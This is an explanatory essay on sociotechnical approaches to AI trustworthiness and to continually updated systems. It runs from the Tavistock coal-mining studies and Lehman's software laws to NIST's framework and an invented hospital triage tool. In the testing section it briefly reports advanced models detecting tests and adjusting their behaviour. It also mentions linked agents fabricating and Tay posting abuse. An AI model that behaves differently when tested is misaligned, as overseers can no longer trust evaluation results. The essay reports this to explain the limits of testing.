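# Sociotechnical Frameworks for AI Trustworthiness and the Continuous Updating of Systems in Use

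## Sociotechnical systems, trustworthiness and updating: the basic ideas

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that work together towards a purpose and affect one another. Examples include hospital wards, railways and coal mines. Researchers who apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish between a model and a deployed system. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The deployed system is the model in use, together with its interface, data sources, tools, users, operators and rules. These researchers ask whether people should rely on the deployed system, and the answer can change after release even if nobody changes the model.

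Upkeep therefore matters as much as design. A developer can test a model with fixed parameters and publish the results, but the system around it will keep changing, and often the model will too. The main ideas here are older than modern AI, and the earliest came from studies of British coal mines.

### The coal-mining studies and joint optimisation

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social research institute in London, was looking for working practices that could raise productivity in British industry without much new capital. Coal was the country's main source of power, but output in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20 percent, as Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*.

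Mechanisation had changed how miners worked together as well as how they cut coal. Under the older "hand-got" method, small teams dug at short faces and did every task themselves. The longwall method spread the workers along a long face and divided the tasks between shifts, so no team saw the whole job. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, described the results in a 1951 paper. Efficiency had risen, but the change had also brought poor morale, infighting and blame, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the paper.

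The 1951 paper barely covered the case that had most excited its authors. In the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, better roof control had made it possible to work short coalfaces. The miners there had formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as the old hand-got teams had, but with more mechanisation. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. By Trist's account, the regional coal board feared losing managerial control, refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of Haighmoor in print. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise themselves around it, so understanding a workplace requires studying its equipment and organisation together. He began to describe workplaces as sociotechnical systems.

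In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a later Tavistock study, Trist, Higgin and colleagues measured this by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, each group of men did one task and was paid separately. On the "composite" face, the whole team shared its pay equally, rotated through the tasks and started the next task as soon as one was done.

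| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The gap came largely from work that one group created for another. The men who shovelled coal on the conventional face had no stake in how well they set the roof supports, which the next shift had to deal with. The next shift did not object, because the mine paid it for the extra trouble. Work of this sort accounted for 25 of the 32 percentage points in the table. Managers had not noticed, and had recommended the seam to the researchers as "a regular producer, pretty good conditions".

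The comparison covers one coal face of each kind, and Trist and his co-workers claimed to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. They expected the better conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. Pay and division of labour changed together, so the figures cannot separate their effects, but they do support the more modest point that the same machinery can perform very differently under different working arrangements.

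Trist at first spoke of finding the best match between the social and technical sides. Fred Emery, an Australian colleague, introduced the term joint optimisation in the 1960s during a Norwegian project on industrial democracy. It means designing the social and technical parts together so that the whole performs well. This is necessary because the best choice of equipment depends on how work is organised, and vice versa. An engineer who picks the fastest machine but treats the organisation as fixed, or a manager who redesigns jobs but treats the machine as fixed, can improve one part and leave the whole worse off.

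A good match between social and technical systems can also decay. In 1953 workers at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, took up a suggestion from the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice that a group of workers should run a group of looms. The method did well in the automatic weaving shed and then spread to the non-automatic ones, where it gradually broke down. Trist mentions no change in the looms, but he reports that training lapsed, that new middle managers knew little of what their predecessors had done, and that senior managers had turned their attention to marketing.

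### Open systems and unfinished design

The Tavistock researchers took a second idea, the open system, from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An open system exchanges material, energy or information with its surroundings. A living body, the standard example, takes in food, transforms it and gives off waste, and it stays stable only as long as this exchange continues. Trist and Emery likewise thought of a firm as something that people have to hold steady by constant adjustment.

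Emery and Trist (1965), in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, argued that this picture was incomplete. They wrote 1 for the organisation, 2 for its environment and L for a lawful connection between events, which gives four sorts of connection:

- L₁₁ links processes inside the organisation to one another.
- L₁₂ and L₂₁ are the exchanges between organisation and environment, one for each direction.
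- L₂₂ links parts of the environment to one another. Emery and Trist called this the environment's causal texture.

Open-systems theory had dealt with the exchanges and neglected L₂₂, the links within the environment itself. One example of what can follow is a British food company that held about 65 percent of the market for a canned vegetable. The company put several million pounds into an automated factory that could make only long runs of that product. While the factory was being built, postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended, and small firms started canning imported fruit and wanted winter work for their machines. The growth of frozen vegetables had meanwhile left large crops that were unfit for freezing but fit for canning, and supermarkets wanted cheap goods to sell under their own names. Together, these developments gave the small canners over half the market within three years,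 where shops' own brands had previously held less than 1 percent. The managers recognised the pattern too late, and the factory could not switch to other products until the company had developed some.

Emery and Trist sorted environments into four types by how tightly their parts connect. In the simplest, good and bad things are scattered at random and hardly change. In a "clustered" environment they are connected, so it helps to know the environment and plan. A "disturbed-reactive" environment contains rivals who anticipate one another's moves. In a "turbulent field" the environment itself changes through the combined effect of large organisations, public regulation and constant research and development, and the consequences of an action may grow far beyond what anyone expected. No organisation can adapt to a turbulent field alone. Emery and Trist presented these as ideal types and illustrated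 them with two case histories, but did not test them. Emery (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, conceded that the word "turbulent" had caught the eye, "if not much more".

A finished design will stop fitting its surroundings if they keep changing. In 1976, Albert Cherns distilled the Tavistock work into nine principles of design, two of which address this problem. The principle of incompletion, according to a summary of *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, is that design is a continuing process that never ends. Under minimal critical specification, designers specify only what is essential. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains that this leaves later job-holders room to respond to needs the designers could not foresee. Cherns left open how much is essential in a given case, which is hard to decide for a safety-critical system because nobody has tested what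 the designers leave unspecified.

### Why programs in use have to change

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Meir Lehman had studied how IBM's programmers worked and how the company's OS/360 operating system grew from release to release. In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, Lehman (1980) classified programs by how they relate to the world in which they run.

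An S-program, such as a routine that sorts a list of numbers, has a complete formal specification and is correct if it meets that specification. A P-program tackles a problem that people can state precisely but can solve only approximately, such as playing chess. An E-program mechanises a human or social activity, as payroll software does. E-programs pose a special difficulty because, as Lehman put it, "The program has become a part of the world it models" (quoted in Adrian Colyer's 2020 commentary on the paper). People change how they work once they have the program, which creates new requirements, and the program no longer quite fits the activity. A proof that it meets its specification is then of limited use, because the activity described in the specification has since changed.

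Lehman's law of continuing change follows from this. Under the law, as reprinted in Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program in use that reflects some outside reality "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful" until replacing it costs less than keeping it. Under a companion law, change makes a program more complex unless someone works to prevent it.

In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and Ramil explain that software decays because it has assumptions about the world built into it, and these go out of date while the code stays the same. On their account, maintaining software largely means keeping those assumptions up to date.

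*Towards a better understanding of software evolution* covers nine open-source projects, with 705 official releases and a combined 108 years of history. Of Lehman's eight laws (he had added three by then), only continuing change and continuing growth held for every project. This is decent evidence for the law of continuing change, but projects with long release histories are ones that people kept changing, so they cannot show what happens to a program that people keep using but leave unchanged. That half of the law depends on the argument from outdated assumptions.

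### Trust and trustworthiness

We will use an invented example from here on. The emergency department of a hospital uses a triage tool to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A nurse enters the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and types a short note. A model returns a score from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), with a sentence of explanation. The nurse may overrule the score. Under the hospital's rules, a doctor must see anyone with a score of 1 or 2 within ten minutes.

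Trust is the nurses' reliance on the tool, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify that reliance for a given purpose in a given setting. A tool that is trustworthy for adults, for example, may not be for infants. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Nurses may accept every score from a tool that regularly misses strokes in young adults, or ignore a tool that is more accurate than they are. A survey of how much the staff trust the tool therefore measures their attitude, and the hospital needs other evidence to find out whether that trust is justified.

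Lists of the relevant qualities vary. A widely used one comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, names seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and goes on doing so;
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
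- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or degrades gracefully;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and can hold someone responsible;
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system produced an output and what the output means for its purpose;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

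NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and describes all seven as attributes of a sociotechnical system. It takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which requires performance without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim that the triage tool is reliable therefore applies only for a certain period and under certain conditions, whether or not anyone has written them down.

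The framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and it warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when protecting privacy reduces accuracy. It therefore works well as a checklist but poorly as a test of whether a system is trustworthy. In July 2026 NIST's site still carried the 2023 text, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

### Four meanings of "continuously updated"

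A vendor who calls the triage tool "continuously updated" could mean several things, with different consequences for anyone who has to vouch for the tool.

**Learning during use.** The tool may adjust its own parameters as it works. After each patient leaves, it compares the score with what happened, such as an admission to intensive care, and corrects itself slightly. Computer scientists call the general ability lifelong or continual learning. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) defines it to include learning new tasks that nobody specified in advance, though the triage tool only keeps learning the same task. The tool that scores patients on Friday therefore differs slightly from the one the hospital tested on Monday, and no person has approved the change.

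**Periodic retraining.** The vendor may instead train a new version every January on the past year's records, test it, and install it in place of the old one. For the rest of the year the hospital uses a fixed model, meaning one whose parameters do not change. Before each replacement, someone can compare the two versions and reject the new one.

**Changes around the model.** The hospital can change the system without changing the model's parameters. It can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every case, give the model a memory of a patient's earlier visits, add a filter that withholds uncertain scores, or connect the model to a tool that looks up blood results. A one-line edit to the instructions can alter many patients' scores, and hospital staff can make it in an afternoon without telling the vendor. Programmers who use AI coding tools already keep files of written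 rules for the tool and revise them as a project goes on. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) sorts the reasons for such revisions into six categories and examines whether a project's code and documents follow the rules more closely after a revision.

**An unchanged model in changing use.** Suppose, finally, that nobody alters the software. A nearby clinic closes, and older and sicker patients start to arrive. Experienced nurses retire, and their replacements, who have never done triage without the tool, seldom overrule it. Someone notices that the word "collapsed" in a note tends to produce a 2, and the habit of typing it spreads. A year later every file on the server is the same, but the tool is scoring different patients from different notes, and nurses question its scores less often. If an update means a deliberate or automatic change to the deployed system (its parameters,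 instructions, memory, filters, tools or working procedures), there has been no update. The tool still needs maintenance, which includes watching for changes like these as well as repairing and updating the software.

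## The parts of an AI system and how trustworthiness depends on all of them

The hospital with the triage tool could change none of the files on its server and still end up with a less trustworthy system. To judge such a system, people need to know its parts. Philosophers of technology often name three: technologies, people, and the rules people follow. In 2020, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, added two more for AI. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) explains that he did so because older sociotechnical systems learn and adapt only through their human members, whereas some AI programs also learn and adapt by themselves.

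### Five building blocks

A technical artefact, such as the blood-pressure cuff at the triage desk, is a physical object together with a plan for its use. People can change the plan without changing the object, for instance by using the cuff's readings to decide who gets a bed as well as who sees a doctor first.

Human agents include users, operators and designers. Nurses use the triage tool, the hospital's technicians keep it running, and the vendor's engineers design it. Van de Poel counts designers as part of a system that needs continual redesign to keep working. People can depart from the roles designers planned for them, which is a risk when a nurse ignores a correct score but a safeguard when a nurse notices that a patient with normal readings looks very ill.

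In this vocabulary, institutions are rules, not organisations. Van de Poel describes them using a grammar from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, which has five elements: who the rule applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action is, under what conditions, and what happens if they disobey. The hospital's rule that doctors must see anyone with a score of 1 or 2 within ten minutes has the first four, and a penalty for late doctors would add the fifth. The nurses' habit of typing "collapsed" to get a patient seen sooner has only three, because nobody requires it or punishes nurses who don't do it. It still counts as an institution, so the list of parts has to include unwritten habits.

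The two additions are artificial agents and technical norms. An artificial agent is a program that acts on its own, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. A technical norm is a rule in code that governs such agents, as institutions govern people. For example, a norm might stop the triage tool from moving any type of patient by more than one level based on a week's learning. Designers can write a technical norm so that the program always follows it, whereas a nurse can knowingly break a hospital rule.

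Whether the triage tool is an agent depends on how the vendor updates it. If its parameters stay fixed between yearly replacements, it does not adapt in van de Poel's sense and is better classed as an artefact. A version that adjusts its own parameters after every patient is an artificial agent.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Knowing a system's parts is not enough to judge whether it is safe or fair. For that judgement, van de Poel distinguishes between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those the designers aim for. An artefact embodies a value if it promotes that value because people designed it to. Realised values are those people actually get when the system is in use.

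An artifact must meet both halves of the definition to embody a value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers had good intentions.

Van de Poel wants a category for embodied values because intentions and results can both mislead. Good intentions show little about the product, and one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the cause may have been misuse or a freak event. People can also try to assess an embodied value before release, when there are no results yet.

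The definition for a whole system is looser, because nobody designs an entire hospital. A system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the components people designed to promote it, even if the other components don't embody the value. Redesigning one part may therefore be enough to make triage fairer. Van de Poel thinks the rules are often a good candidate, since they shape how people deal with one another and with the equipment.

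If the results differ from what the designers intended, the remedy depends on the cause. Nurses may be leaving the note blank, in which case better training could help without changing the tool. The vendor may have wanted a tool for all ages but trained it only on adults, so the tool needs a new design. Or the tool may do everything its designers asked, while patients who speak little English get shorter notes and lower priority. In that case, nobody listed equal treatment across languages as an aim, so the hospital has to revise the aims first.

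AI adds a further problem. An artificial agent embodies a value only while its behaviour promotes that value, and it may adapt until its behaviour no longer does. Van de Poel calls this disembodying the value. Suppose the triage tool learns from admissions to intensive care. Doctors seldom send very frail patients there, because the treatment may do them more harm than good, so the tool starts to score frail patients as less urgent. Its designers wanted it to find the patients in greatest need, but it has learned to predict who is admitted to intensive care.

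Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an extreme example. In 2016, internet trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages.

Designers cannot foresee all such changes, because they depend on inputs that nobody has seen yet. Van de Poel concludes that people must monitor the realised values of AI systems and keep redesigning the systems. Designers can also fix some technical norms so that the system cannot change them through learning. The argument shows that values can be lost, but not how often this happens. Adaptation may also help a system serve its values in new circumstances.

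*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) likewise calls for continuous evolution, because AI in general is imperfect and fallible. It also warns that halting a workflow that includes AI can itself be risky if some of the people involved do not know that it has stopped.

### The same algorithm in five welfare offices

To illustrate how trustworthiness depends on the other parts of a system, Kudina and van de Poel describe an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. The fairness of the outcome depends partly on the algorithm, but several mathematical measures of fairness conflict, and choosing between them requires knowing who is most at risk from a wrong decision. Even with a well-chosen measure, fairness also depends on whether staff may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether citizens can object and appeal,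 and whether the political climate favours catching fraud or avoiding false accusations.

Kudina and van de Poel give no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of honest claimants, and the algorithm wrongly flags 200 of them in each group. The algorithm is fair by one common measure, equal false-positive rates. Many people in group B speak the official language as a second language and find it hard to answer the agency's letters. The table shows how many honest people lose their benefits under different arrangements.

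| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must accept every flag; no appeal | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Staff may overrule flags; no appeal | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Staff may overrule flags; appeal in the official language only | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Staff may overrule flags; appeal with interpreters | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Staff may overrule flags but face political pressure to find fraud; appeal with interpreters | 80 | 90 | 170 |

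In the second row, staff are assumed to clear 80 percent of the honest people in group A but half of those in group B, whose explanations they find harder to follow. Half of the remaining people in group A then appeal successfully. In group B, a tenth do so without interpreters and half do with them. Under political pressure, staff clear 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B before any appeals.

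Discretion prevents many wrongful decisions but opens a gap between the groups. A right of appeal that few people in group B can use widens the gap in relative terms, and interpreters narrow it again. Political pressure makes the groups almost equal, but only because staff now do less for everyone. How someone ranks these offices depends on whether they care more about equality between groups or the number of people wronged. Measuring the algorithm alone could not distinguish the five offices.

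The algorithm still matters. If it wrongly flagged 20 people in each group instead of 200, every number in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, other things equal. A real case of this general kind is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used a system that wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories.

### Three other frameworks

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, reached a similar view from inside computer science. Their target was research on fair machine learning, which usually treated fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs. They call this a category error: fairness belongs to whole social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and the model is only a subsystem. (Safety engineers say much the same about safety.) They describe five "abstraction traps", ways in which designers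 go wrong by leaving out the social setting:

- The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor may guarantee that a risk score for defendants keeps racial disparity below some limit if courts apply certain thresholds. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and may depart from them in biased ways, so the guarantee may not hold for the decisions to detain or release people.
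- The portability trap is the reuse of a tool in a setting it does not suit. French engineers designed lighting equipment for West Africa without considering how villages there would share generators or pay for electricity, and it failed.
- The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture all of fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical.
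- The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a technology changes the people around it. When two similar hospitals installed CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians.
- The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst and his co-authors suggest going through the traps in reverse order, so that designers first ask whether to build anything. For pre-trial risk scores, that means comparing the tool with alternatives such as a policy of releasing people charged with non-violent crimes. If designers go ahead, they should run pilot studies to see how judges respond, talk to the people affected, state which setting the tool is for, and include human decisions in the model of the system. The paper argues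 from examples and does not test whether this procedure leads to fairer systems. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) later applied the traps to several subfields of AI research and judged all of them prone to the formalism trap.

Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, start from a theory of trust between people and organisations, in which people judge others on ability (are they good at the task?), benevolence (do they look after my interests?) and integrity (do they keep to values I accept?). Singh and Mayer cross these with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency to make a grid of twelve cells, each with questions for an organisation that uses AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages would ask, under ability and fairness, whether the system has the data to make equitable decisions. Under benevolence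 and transparency, the bank would ask whether the system tells rejected applicants anything that could help them succeed next time.

The three judgements can differ. If the bank's system favours married applicants, a married couple who object to this may find it high in benevolence, at least towards them, but low in integrity. Singh and Mayer also point out that greater ability can reduce trust. People who expect a system that catches rule-breakers to harm them will trust it less the better it works. This makes it difficult to add up the answers across rows or columns, as they suggest, because a point for ability may mean more trust from one group and less from another. A separate scorecard for each group would avoid some of the problem. Singh and Mayer present the grid as a starting point for research and do not report a trial of it.

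Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, return to the Tavistock idea of joint optimisation. Like earlier writers, they divide a system into social and technical subsystems, but they want designers to work on four levels: individual pairings of people and AI, organisations, ecosystems of connected organisations, and society. They argue that good design at one level does not guarantee good results at the next. For example, the triage tool may work well in its own hospital but send so many urgent cases to a shared scanner that patients elsewhere wait longer.

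Xu and Gao offer nine design principles, most of which put people in charge. They say humans should lead in collaboration with AI, have the final say in decisions and guide what people and machines learn from one another. This can conflict with joint optimisation, because always giving people the final say may not produce the best overall result. In the second welfare office, staff discretion helped one group much more than the other. Xu and Gao also exaggerate how new their approach is when they describe older systems as static and relatively closed, since Emery and Trist were writing about open systems in turbulent environments in 1965. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their principles still need validation.

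| Framework | What counts as a part | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Five building blocks | Artefacts, people, rules, artificial agents, technical norms | Design some parts for the desired values, monitor the results, redesign |
| Abstraction traps | The model, its data, and the people and institutions that act on its output | Ask whether to build at all, then study the setting and model human decisions |
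| Scorecard | AI agents and databases, with the people and organisations that have a stake in them | Answer questions about ability, benevolence and integrity |
| Intelligent sociotechnical systems | Social and technical subsystems on four levels | Optimise them together on every level, with people in charge |

Of the four frameworks, the five building blocks are the most useful for taking inventory, and the traps are the most useful for deciding whether to start a project. Only the scorecard is built around the point of view of the person who has to trust the system. Xu and Gao's framework has the widest scope but helps least in deciding what to leave out.

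### What trustworthiness researchers study

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2026), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues looked at how far research has taken up the sociotechnical view. They reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, though AIES 2025 took place too late to be included. A full-text search for "trustworthiness" returned 241 records. They removed 6 extended abstracts, then 25 papers that met an exclusion criterion, such as discussing the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. They removed another 167 that did not engage with the subject closely enough. This left 43 papers, 12 from AIES and 31 from FAccT.

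Transparency was the most common dimension of trustworthiness, appearing in 21 of the 43 papers, followed by accountability and explainability with 12 each. Safety and reliability appeared in only 3 each, although NIST treats reliability as part of the base for the other characteristics. Mehrotra and his co-authors also found that researchers often conflated trust with trustworthiness, for instance by measuring how often people followed a system's advice or how much they said they trusted it.

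Thirty-four papers included no explicit verification or validation, meaning evidence that a system has the qualities in question, on paper or under real conditions. Some of these papers could hardly have included any, since about a third of the collection was normative rather than empirical. But even if all of the normative papers are among the 34, about 20 of the 34 are empirical.

The Mehrotra team also used van de Poel's three kinds of value, and judged that in 32 of 43 papers the intended values did not translate directly into realised ones. The most common reason, in 10 papers, was that a system did not fit its social context. These counts are not a failure rate for AI systems in use, because the gap can be a limitation of a study rather than a failure of a deployed system. In the example the team discusses at length, the study aimed to help people assess whether automated decisions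 are fair, but it measured how well explanations worked in a controlled setting.

The coding relied on judgement, though the three coders' agreement rose from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.91 after discussion (1 is perfect agreement). The search would also have missed work on safe or fair systems that never used the word "trustworthiness". Within those limits, the review is good evidence that ideas in this literature are seldom tested in real settings. It also found little attention to how trust grows or erodes over time, and recommends studies that follow systems for longer.

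### Where does the system end?

If a welfare system includes the political climate, it is hard to say what lies outside it, since newspapers influence politicians and schools influence newspaper readers. A framework that includes everything doesn't help an engineer decide what to examine, and it lets anyone blame a failure on a distant cause. Some writers accept that the boundary is vague. Xu and Gao refer to "fuzzy boundaries", and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) maps automatic property valuation inside a dotted line that represents a porous boundary.

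When a system's boundary is vague, people can count something as part of the system when they claim credit and as outside it when they explain a fault. *A formal theory on problem space as a semantic world model* (2026) describes this inconsistency as a common failure in systems engineering. A vendor could do this with the triage nurses by including their corrections in the accuracy figures but treating a missed correction as user error. The paper proposes declaring the boundary at the start and assigning everything to one of three classes: the system itself, the external systems it interacts with, or the environment it operates in.

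A system's boundary can be clearly stated and still be in the wrong place. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components such as interfaces and content filters. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that this leaves out the user. Readers may then overlook remedies that do not change a technical component, such as training requirements, new working procedures or a ban.

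Selbst and colleagues concede that including every person and thing would destroy the benefits of abstraction. As a compromise, they ask designers to include at least one technical and one social element and to say which parts they are focusing on. This sets a minimum but gives no rule for when to stop adding parts.

The welfare example suggests a rough test. A part belongs inside the boundary if a plausible change to it would alter the result someone is vouching for. For a claim about wrongful accusations, staff discretion and interpreters pass this test, but office furniture does not. The test is imperfect because people often learn that a part mattered only after it has changed, so they will sometimes have to redraw the boundary while the system is in use. But it does focus the dispute on a particular claim, which evidence can help settle, rather than on the system in general.

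### Do designers embed values, or does use produce them?

One objection to van de Poel's account is that nobody can put values into code. Code consists of instructions, and on this view people attribute values to it because of what happens when it runs among other people. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for jobs in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral but that a social network showed to fewer women than men. The network sold space by auction, and advertisers paid more to reach young women, so a system that kept costs down reached fewer of them. The main cause was this difference in price, which an engineer searching the code for a bias against women would have missed.

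A harder case for van de Poel is a missile defence system that protects a city until the enemy finds a way around it. The system then no longer protects the city, even though its code has not changed, and critics ask whether it still embodies the value of protecting lives.

One could fairly reply that, on van de Poel's definition, an artefact has to promote a value only under appropriate circumstances, so the defence system may still embody protection while no longer realising it. But someone must then say which circumstances are appropriate, and if the enemy's new tactics become normal, it matters little that the system embodies protection under the old ones.

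Kudina and van de Poel have since moved some way towards the critics. They say that values guide people in difficult situations but also arise from what people do with technology, which can challenge old values and suggest new ones. A hospital might adopt the triage tool for speed, then find that patients resent being sorted by a machine, and come to value a human greeting it had taken for granted. Both sides can therefore agree on monitoring the system after release, but they differ over what to look for. If designers embed values, the main task is to check results against a list of aims, but if use also produces values, the list needs regular revision too.

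### Is trustworthiness a property or a relationship?

Trustworthiness here means a set of qualities that justify relying on a system. Singh and Mayer define it instead as a person's judgement about someone or something they might trust. On their definition, patients can make a tool trustworthy by thinking well of it, even when they are wrong about it. That is a good reason to call what they describe perceived trustworthiness and to treat whether the patients are right as a separate question.

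Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, reject the idea that trustworthiness is a property of a system. They argue that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy, because trust is a moral relationship that people live out over time. Trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them and expecting honesty, respect and responsiveness in return. A program cannot owe anyone these things, so users' trust lies in their relationships with the people behind it, such as developers, operators and lawmakers.

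Amugongo and his co-authors draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. They propose four principles (communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity), all centred on long-term collaboration with communities. Developers would involve a community throughout a project and record whom they consulted and how they used the answers. The paper illustrates this with cases from healthcare and education.

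Certification can miss what matters to people. For example, an explanation may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the patient who receives it. But a good relationship with developers cannot replace evidence about a system's performance. A community may have worked closely with honest developers for years and still rely on a tool that misses strokes in young adults, which only testing would reveal.

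The two views are easier to combine if the system includes people. The hospital and the vendor are then parts of the system, and their qualities can include honesty, responsiveness and a willingness to correct mistakes. A list of qualities can therefore cover much of what Amugongo and his colleagues care about, but it leaves out patients' history with these institutions. A patient whom the hospital has deceived may have good reason to refuse an accurate tool that another patient has good reason to accept, and improving the tool would not remove that reason.

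## What testing a fixed model before release can and cannot show

To show that the triage tool works, a vendor usually starts by testing its model before any hospital uses it. Testers can run a fixed model on the same cases repeatedly, compare it with older versions and find faults before they harm patients. But the hospital needs to know how the whole system will behave later, with its own patients and nurses, and testing the model shows this only if several assumptions hold.

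### From a test score to a prediction

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a directed evaluation as a series of steps. The evaluator chooses a target, such as a risk of harm, decides how to measure it, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is good enough.

Suppose the triage vendor tests version 4 of its model on the records of 1,000 past patients. A panel of senior doctors judged that half of these patients were urgent, meaning they needed to see a doctor within ten minutes. The vendor will release the model if its classification matches the panel's for at least 90 percent of patients. Version 4 correctly flags 90 percent of the urgent patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, so it passes.

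By testing version 4 alone, the vendor assumes hospitals will run the same model in the same set-up. A hospital may instead rewrite the model's instructions, or feed it notes that another program has summarised. Combining programs can produce errors that none of them makes alone. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites research on medical systems made up of several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents that rarely made things up when working alone did so at rates approaching 14 percent when linked, because one agent's errors led the next to fabricate.

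The vendor also assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the records. The table shows what happens if only 5 percent of patients in a real emergency department are urgent.

| | Test records | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent patients | 500 | 50 |
| Urgent patients flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Other patients flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 32% |
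| Agreement with the panel | 90% | 90% |

The model's error rates are the same in both columns, but two out of three flags in the department are false alarms. The vendor's measure does not reveal this, because agreement stays at 90 percent. A tool that never flagged anyone in the department would score higher, at 95 percent.

Another weakness of the scoring rule is that it counts all errors equally, so missing a heart attack lowers the model's score no more than urgently sending someone with a sprained ankle to a doctor. Published tests can have the same fault. Aránguiz Dias and her co-authors mention a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for web-using agents that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

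The 90 percent threshold is a judgement about how much error is acceptable, which depends on the consequences of errors. False alarms matter less in a department with doctors to spare than in one where each false alarm keeps another patient waiting, and the vendor has to choose a threshold without knowing which kind of department will buy the tool.

Finally, the vendor infers that the tool will go on performing as it did in the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that it may not, because the data can change over time (drift), people can change their behaviour in response to the system's outputs, and they can find new uses for it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the most advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour. It adds that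 METR, an independent evaluation organisation, no longer considers capability tests before release sufficient for accountability.

When the assumptions do hold, a test can be precise. If the triage model misses none of 300 strokes drawn at random from a hospital's records, the vendor can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of such strokes, because a model with a higher miss rate would catch all 300 less than one time in twenty. That margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. Even a larger sample would not account for changes in the patients, the notes or the nurses.

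### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a framework that adds the missing context in layers. They drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems as well as in faulty components. The layers differ in what evaluators examine:

- **Capability** covers the model and other technical components, such as training data and filters. An evaluator might ask whether the triage model scores patients correctly, and whether it does worse when nurses write notes in a second language.
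- **Human interaction** covers what happens when people use the system. Do nurses make better decisions with the tool, and do they notice when it is wrong?
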